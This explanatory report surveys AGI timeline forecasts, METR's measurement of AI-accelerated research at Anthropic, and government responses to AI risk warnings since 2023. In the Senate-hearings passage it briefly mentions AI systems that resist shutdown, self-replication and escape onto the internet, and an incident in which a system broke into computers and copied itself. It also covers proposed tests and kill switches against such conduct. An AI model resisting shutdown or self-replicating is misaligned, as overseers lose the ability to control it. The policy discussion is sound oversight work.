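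Those forecasts are conditional, and multiplying them by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. LEAP's experts were thus considerably more cautious than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, even though they answered more than a year later and their definition of AGI doesn't require the ability to wire a house.

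One reason to be cautious about the number is that the panel was forecasting its own future opinion. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, but also expects colleagues to argue for ten years about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The institute has misreported this kind of question before. It originally said that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of panelists would say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. It corrected the wording after critics objected, as a reader noted under *Introducing LEAP*.

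Experts on average gave a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity by 2040, though they put the chance of AGI by then at only about 20%. The 70% consists of a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. Most of them apparently expect AI to change much of society without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI. People who had answered the same question in the summer of 2025 rated AI's importance higher on average this time, and the increase was about twice as large among superforecasters as among experts.

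LEAP also asked about a more measurable milestone, an eight-hour time horizon, meaning that AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a human expert that long. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The forecasts behind each median vary widely. Sarma and colleagues note that in a 2025 survey wave, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (such as the Riemann hypothesis) by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

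### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters there predicted the first general AI system for November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. For a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests, the predicted date was September 2027.

In 2020, the forecasters thought AGI was 50 years away. By February 2026, their median forecast was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours, although that was two years later than the median a year earlier.

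The definition has four conditions, including a test of general robotic ability and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. 80,000 Hours objects that this is too strict, because robotics lags behind, and too lax, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A system that meets the robotics condition could arrive well after one that transforms office work.

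In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, the November 2030 date is not a forecast of when AI will first become dangerous or economically important.

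Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI. Superforecasters without that interest have given much later dates for the same definition. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 of them gave a 25% chance by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030.

### The AI Futures Project

The earliest detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent.

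The group's dates have gone back and forth, and news coverage has made the changes look stranger than they were. In January 2026 several outlets reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, gave the early 2030s for AI that codes by itself and 2034 for superintelligence. But Longterm Wiki summarises a clarification from the group that the press had compared an old mode with a new median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect AI to take longer. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

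Forecast timelines lengthened in 2025, though less than the headlines suggested. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update, in August, shortened the forecast only slightly more.

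The November update changed the forecasts much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

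A report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, did more than anything else to change their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

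They then projected forward in several ways. One extends the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its ability to pick experiments worth running, and predicts a superhuman researcher between July and September 2027. Another extends the trend in how much extra work staff say they get done with AI, and gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May.

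The dates are close together, but several of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those sources would affect every method that relies on them. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group also published in a hurry and says its modelling may contain mistakes, though it doubts they would overturn the conclusion. A forecast that moved three years because of one report about one company could move back. It could also be right, and to its credit the group says exactly what it expects and when.

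Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation when it is only a serious possibility. He wonders why those people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

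### Company leaders and commentators

AI company leaders generally say human-level AI is two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei expected AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI's internal goal was to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that the company might completely fail to reach it, HotNews.ro reports.

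The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had resisted short timelines, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

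Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long expected slower progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts his view that AGI is several decades away with Lifland's median at the time, about 2031. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He still counts as a sceptic of short timelines, though 2040 is only 14 years away and most people wouldn't call a 20% chance within about two years sceptical.

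Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, falls in between. For AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for late dates partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

### A small poll from October 2026

The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, run online from October 1 to 9, 2026, is the most recent survey and one of the weakest. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years.

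The 22% figure represents 23 of 103 people. Even if Cybernews had drawn the 103 at random from all AI researchers, the true figure could easily be 14% or 30%. Anyone who had contributed to a preprint qualified, so the sample may be quite different from the conference authors whom AI Impacts surveys.

The answers also sit awkwardly together. Just over half the respondents said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, yet two-thirds said it existed already or would arrive within five years. At least 19 people must have said both. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, which is a perfectly coherent view, but a few may not have thought very hard about it. For superintelligence, the share who thought a breakthrough was necessary rose to 70%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

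The poll is still some evidence that opinion has shifted since the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. It can't show by how much, because the two had different respondents, definitions and questions.

### The figures side by side

| Who | When | Forecast of what | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Grace; 738 researchers | 2022 | HLMI (full automation of labor) | 2059 (2164) |
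| Grace and colleagues; 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | HLMI (full automation of labor) | 2047 (2116) |
| AI Impacts, from Portfolio; 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | HLMI (full automation of labor) | 2042 (2098) |
| LEAP experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical jobs, as judged by the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same source | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
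| Metaculus; about 1,900 forecasters | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Cybernews, from Playtech; 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | Median answer: three to five years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The rows describe different events, so the gap between two dates doesn't measure how far two groups disagree. The four AI Impacts rows are the exception, because their definitions stayed the same.

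### Who is missing

The AI Impacts sample probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who have seen the most capable models. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and those companies publish less and less at the conferences it uses.

Adding more people from the leading companies would not change the survey's average much. If the 1,580 respondents gave an average chance of 50% for HLMI by 2042, and AI Impacts added a hundred people from those companies who all said 90%, the average would rise only to about 52%. A survey that weights everyone equally cannot settle whether people with better information should count for more than people without it.

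There is a case for giving more weight to forecasts from researchers inside AI companies, and it may get stronger. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will be basing their forecasts on outdated models.

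But company staff are a biased sample too. People who think AGI is close are more likely to take a job building it, and many staff own shares whose value depends on it. 80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been too optimistic in the past but more accurate about recent progress than the other groups. It guesses that AGI will arrive somewhat later than the leaders say, perhaps by only a few years.

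LEAP includes people from industry, but its median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio. Metaculus doesn't know what most of its forecasters do for a living, and the AI Futures Project's forecast represents the views of a few people who work closely together. Nobody has published a large survey of AI researchers conducted since the Riemann proof and the METR report came out in November 2026.

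## Why do forecasts differ by decades, and how accurate have they been?

Differing definitions explain some of the spread, but even with the same definition, forecasts depend a great deal on who answers and how the question is worded. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, using the same definition of HLMI as AI Impacts. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected HLMI by 2030. For the published researchers AI Impacts surveyed at about the same time, the corresponding year was 2042. AI Digest had found its forecasters mainly through X and its own newsletter, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

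### The wording of the question

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, researchers expected full automation of labor 56 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The two dates ought to be close together, and if anything full automation should come first.

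Small differences between the questions might affect the answers. Adamczewski notes that only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation comes after several others about particular occupations, and someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

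Respondents may also confuse what machines could do with what employers will have them do. The survey tells them to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both cases. Yet Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed this literature, describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and a busy respondent could read the question the same way.

Forecasts also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, researchers asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely it was by a given year put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The definition was the same, but the date for even odds moved from about 2043 to about 2063. For full automation, the first group gave a 50% chance within 70 years, while the second gave only a 10% chance within 50.

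### From answers to a single date

AI Impacts has fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This family of curves has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Some of the fits are very poor. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. However, when Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

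The method of combining the curves matters far more. Averaging the years gives useless results because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for even odds of full automation was about 784,000 years. AI Impacts therefore averages the probabilities for each year. That works better, but a minority who think something will probably never happen can keep the average low for centuries. In the 2023 results, the average probability of full automation does not reach 80% until 2843.

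Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, since both questions are about the same thing. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published dates for the same probabilities, based on HLMI alone, were 2031, 2047 and 2110. The same survey can therefore give a 50% date of 2047 or 2073, depending on how an analyst combines the answers. There is a decent argument for pooling the two questions, but a much weaker one for using the median, which Adamczewski admits choosing mostly for convenience.

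No method of combining the answers can remove the disagreement underneath. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

### Projecting from computing power

Some forecasters build a model instead of collecting opinions. One approach is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, project how much developers will be able to afford over time, and find the year when that will be enough.

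The amount of computation needed to train human-level AI is mostly guesswork. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which Sarma and colleagues count among the most influential models, bases its guesses on biology. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then the brain of a 30-year-old, who has lived for roughly 10^9 seconds, has done about 10^24 FLOP. A much higher guess, around 10^41 FLOP, includes the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while the human brain was evolving.

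Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half, so the 17 factors of ten between the two guesses represent about 26 years of growth. Years ago, developers passed the low guess of 10^24 operations without producing a system with anything like the abilities of a 30-year-old, so that guess was too low, but the remaining range is still wide.

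Growth that fast also has to stop at some point. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 4.5-fold a year, it reaches about $410 billion in four years. Cheaper chips and better training methods help, but the forecaster has to predict those too.

### Extrapolating time horizons

The other main approach extends a trend in what AI can already do. METR times human experts on tasks that cover "skills required for research or software engineering" (METR, 2026) and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon at 80% success is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

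METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

Suppose the milestone is a month of work, about 167 hours. In May 2026 the best horizon at 80% success was about 3.1 hours. A month is 54 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 5.75 times. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a month after 23 months, in April 2028. If each takes seven, it gets there after 40 months, in September 2029.

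The starting point is now seven months old. In October Benjamin Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' review of AGI forecasts, thought an earlier forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track (Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Starting from six hours in December, a one-month horizon is 4.8 doublings away, which gives new dates of August 2028 and October 2029. The optimistic date moves four months later because growth from 3.1 hours in May to six in December is closer to the slow rate than to the fast one.

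This calculation leaves out almost everything that people argue about. For example, its result depends on the choice of an 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Closing that gap would take about 14 months at the fast rate and two years at the slow one. Even 80% is not very reliable. If a project needs ten month-long pieces of work and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%.

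METR is also running out of tasks that the newest models fail. Even its updated set has relatively few, so its estimates for the best models depend on a handful of results. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

The rate of doubling could also change. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. The rate could rise instead if AI speeds up its own development.

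An AI that can complete a month-long software project may not be able to do a month of other kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate from ordinary text-based office tasks, and find steady improvement across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend holds, models will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. However, success here means "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than the work of a good employee.

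### Are current methods enough?

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This doubt explains many of the late dates. If current methods are enough, a forecaster can estimate the year by extending a trend. That doesn't work if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. The idea could come next spring or in 2070, so the forecaster has to spread the probability over decades.

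Todd takes the other side, arguing in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: bigger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and better software for running models as agents. All four have kept working so far. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% when AI Digest opened its survey to 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

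The AAAI figure of 76% is hard to interpret now because "current approaches" keep changing. Training agents on long tasks was a minor part of them in early 2025 and is a major part today. Someone who doubted that scaling alone would work could fairly say that companies have done more than scale. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52% of researchers still thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be, according to Playtech. The two polls had different questions and respondents, so the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't measure a change in opinion.

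Mathematics is the best evidence against the sceptics, because novel proofs were supposed to need insight that scaling could not supply. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas, but the gap was small. However, computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train AI on. For now, sceptics can still reasonably doubt that AI will do as well in work where nobody can check the answer.

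### How fast will people use it?

Forecasts of AGI's effects also depend on how quickly businesses adopt it, and economists tend to expect slow adoption. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid progress" by 2030, in which AI could complete years of research in days. Even in that case, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3%. An AI researcher might find so small a drop absurd, but an economist might answer that a firm which gets a highly capable AI in 2029 will still be working out who is liable for its mistakes in 2030.

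The public's disagreement with AI company staff is mostly of another kind. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a study for Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's staff think AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work by the end of the decade. Only 5% of American workers expect this of their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups disagree about what AI will be able to do far more than about what would follow. (Anthropic's staff do have unusually automatable jobs, so some of the gap may be accurate on both sides.)

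The evidence on adoption is mixed so far. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by the end of the year. But Todd also finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet, as most forecasters predicted.

### Does AI research speed itself up?

This dispute affects the dates most. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs ten more years of progress at the 2025 pace. If AI doubles that pace and it stays doubled, the wait is five years. If the pace doubles again after two years, the wait is three and a half years. If it instead returns to the 2025 level after two years, the wait is eight years.

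The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts earlier. METR worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. The main finding is that an index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

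The speed-up looks smaller when only public models are counted. Anthropic had estimated it at 1.7 times when it released its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them much more than that. In informal Slack polls, they said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered without much thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Both numbers can be roughly right. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

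Coding has clearly sped up. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company adopted, and reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The slower parts of the work include waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress still comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

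METR lists plenty of reasons for caution:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.
- Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast.
- METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.
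- The estimate covers one company.

The worst problem is that outsiders can't check the work and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the report harder to verify but says, sensibly, that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

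Still, few people expected even this much. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

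A doubled pace of AI progress does not prove that progress will keep accelerating itself. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts put the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, a tripling of the pace, at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18% if AI could beat human researchers on month-long projects. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, reaches a tripling only at its upper end. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, but its interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before most of the speed-up that METR measured.

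### How did earlier forecasts do?

Nobody can score forecasts for 2042 yet, but the target dates for some shorter-term forecasts have passed. AI Digest's survey is the cleanest set of these because 421 people gave numerical forecasts for the end of 2025.

| What they forecast | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
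| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

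These forecasts of test scores were good, but the revenue forecast was off by almost half. Epoch AI points out that the forecasters were probably more bullish about AI than nearly anyone else. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did.

Todd's scoring from October 2026 covers the previous 18 months and a wider range of people, including Todd. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. On the LEAP panel's question about time horizons, most respondents expected AI to reach three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, which AI had beaten a year early.

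The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave even odds that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but this may also happen early. If the horizon is six hours by the end of this year, it will pass eight by about the end of March 2027, even at the slower rate of doubling. METR may not have enough hard tasks left to measure a horizon that long.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The 2054 date was also inconsistent with the same survey's forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2042, since those tasks include proving theorems. Todd, who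 expected faster progress than most, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

Company leaders erred in the other direction. Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 was wrong by any ordinary standard. At that point, the best models still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's simple computer tasks. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Nothing close to that had happened across the industry by that September, though AI was writing that share of code at Anthropic by November 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18.

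*AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, though many people treated it as science fiction. Todd estimates that actual progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Eighteen months is a short record, though, and progress sped up during that time, so any forecast that extended the older, slower trend was bound to be too low. Over longer periods, the optimists have done badly. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

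### Why good benchmark forecasts don't confirm an AGI date

Epoch AI compared AI Digest's forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups predicted benchmark results about equally well. The later group was slightly ahead, but by too little to mean anything. If accuracy in predicting benchmarks were a sign of good judgement about AGI, one group should have done clearly better.

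Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil could have predicted the same FrontierMath score and still put AGI decades apart, because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to real work. Even when predictions of a score differ, the result may be only weak evidence for either side. Suppose a forecaster with short timelines gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some score this year, and one with long timelines gives 50%. If AI passes it, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the first by about 55 to 45.

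A string of correct forecasts about test scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few models take all the tests. If AI progress is generally faster than expected, scores in coding, mathematics and hacking will all be higher than expected, so five correct forecasts are little more evidence than one. Tests also leave out much of what makes work hard. Even RE-Bench, which METR built to track AI's ability to do AI research, has well-defined problems with quick feedback. A real research project has millions of lines of code and many things going on at once, and researchers may need months to find out that an idea was bad.

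A better test would be a prediction on which the camps disagree. The 2027 forecast by Lifland and colleagues comes close, because Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely. The two forecasts aren't about exactly the same thing, but unless someone deliberately slows progress, one should look much worse than the other by the end of 2028.

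## What did governments do after the warnings of 2023?

Within eight months of the pause letter of March 2023, the US government had collected safety promises from the leading AI companies and ordered them to report on their largest models, and 28 countries had agreed in writing that AI could do catastrophic harm. By the end of 2025, President Trump had cancelled the reporting duty and was trying to stop American states from making AI laws. The warnings clearly influenced parts of the first response, although ChatGPT added a lot to their influence, and the reversal had other causes.

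On March 30, 2023, eight days after the letter, people at a White House briefing laughed when a reporter read out a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped.

### The Senate hearings

On May 16 a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter. Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical", as O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, has their answers:

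- Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, for example of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.
- Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, an agency that could recall products afterwards, and public money for safety research.
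- Montgomery wanted rules for the riskiest uses of AI. Companies would disclose what data they had trained on and assess the impact of their systems. She saw no need for a new agency.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that Montgomery's approach could work for a general-purpose tool, because the same program can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's practical argument was that existing regulators could start at once. Senator Chris Coons replied that they lacked the money and the legal powers. Altman's plan didn't really compete with Montgomery's, since he told Hirono that licences were for the approach to AGI, which he said "may take a long time", and not for what models could do in 2023.

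Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing would have been impossible a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). This suggests that ChatGPT prompted the hearing. Several senators also regretted acting too slowly on social media.

The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the subcommittee his worst fear, Altman said, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

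The one-sentence statement on extinction came out two weeks after that hearing and may well have affected the next one, on July 25. The witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had all signed the statement. In his opening remarks, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal now spoke of human extinction without mentioning that he had misunderstood the warning before. He said the witnesses' testimony had reinforced people's fears of AI out of control, and that he had concluded the country needed an agency. Its work would include research on countermeasures against systems that resist being turned off.

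Blumenthal gave those two speeches ten weeks apart, and in the second he credited the experts directly. But he had already called for testing, disclosure and liability in May, and in July he was still worried about jobs and elections. The warnings seem to have changed his view of what an agency would be for more than they changed his desire for rules.

Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic's tests suggested that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that would-be attackers can't find in textbooks. OpenAI raised its rating of this risk in 2025, which suggests that his timing was about right. He asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain, compulsory safety tests before any new model's release, and money for the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy. Bengio said human-level AI might be only a few years away. He wanted licences and audits, but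 because "no regulation is going to be perfect", he also wanted research into defences against rogue AI, carried out in secure laboratories overseen by several countries.

Russell supported licensing and a national agency, and also proposed some unusually concrete rules. People would have a right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. Companies would have to recall systems that broke the rules, and build in a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, as one did in the Hugging Face attack three years later.

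Hawley said he had seen "absolutely zero movement" on the big technology companies before, and asked whether the Senate would do anything this time. Congress enacted none of the proposals.

### What the companies promised

The White House moved faster, partly because it asked for less. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments, which are listed in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The companies agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to guard unreleased models against theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four commitments concerned labels for AI-generated content, public reports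 on what models can and can't do, research on harms such as bias, and using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

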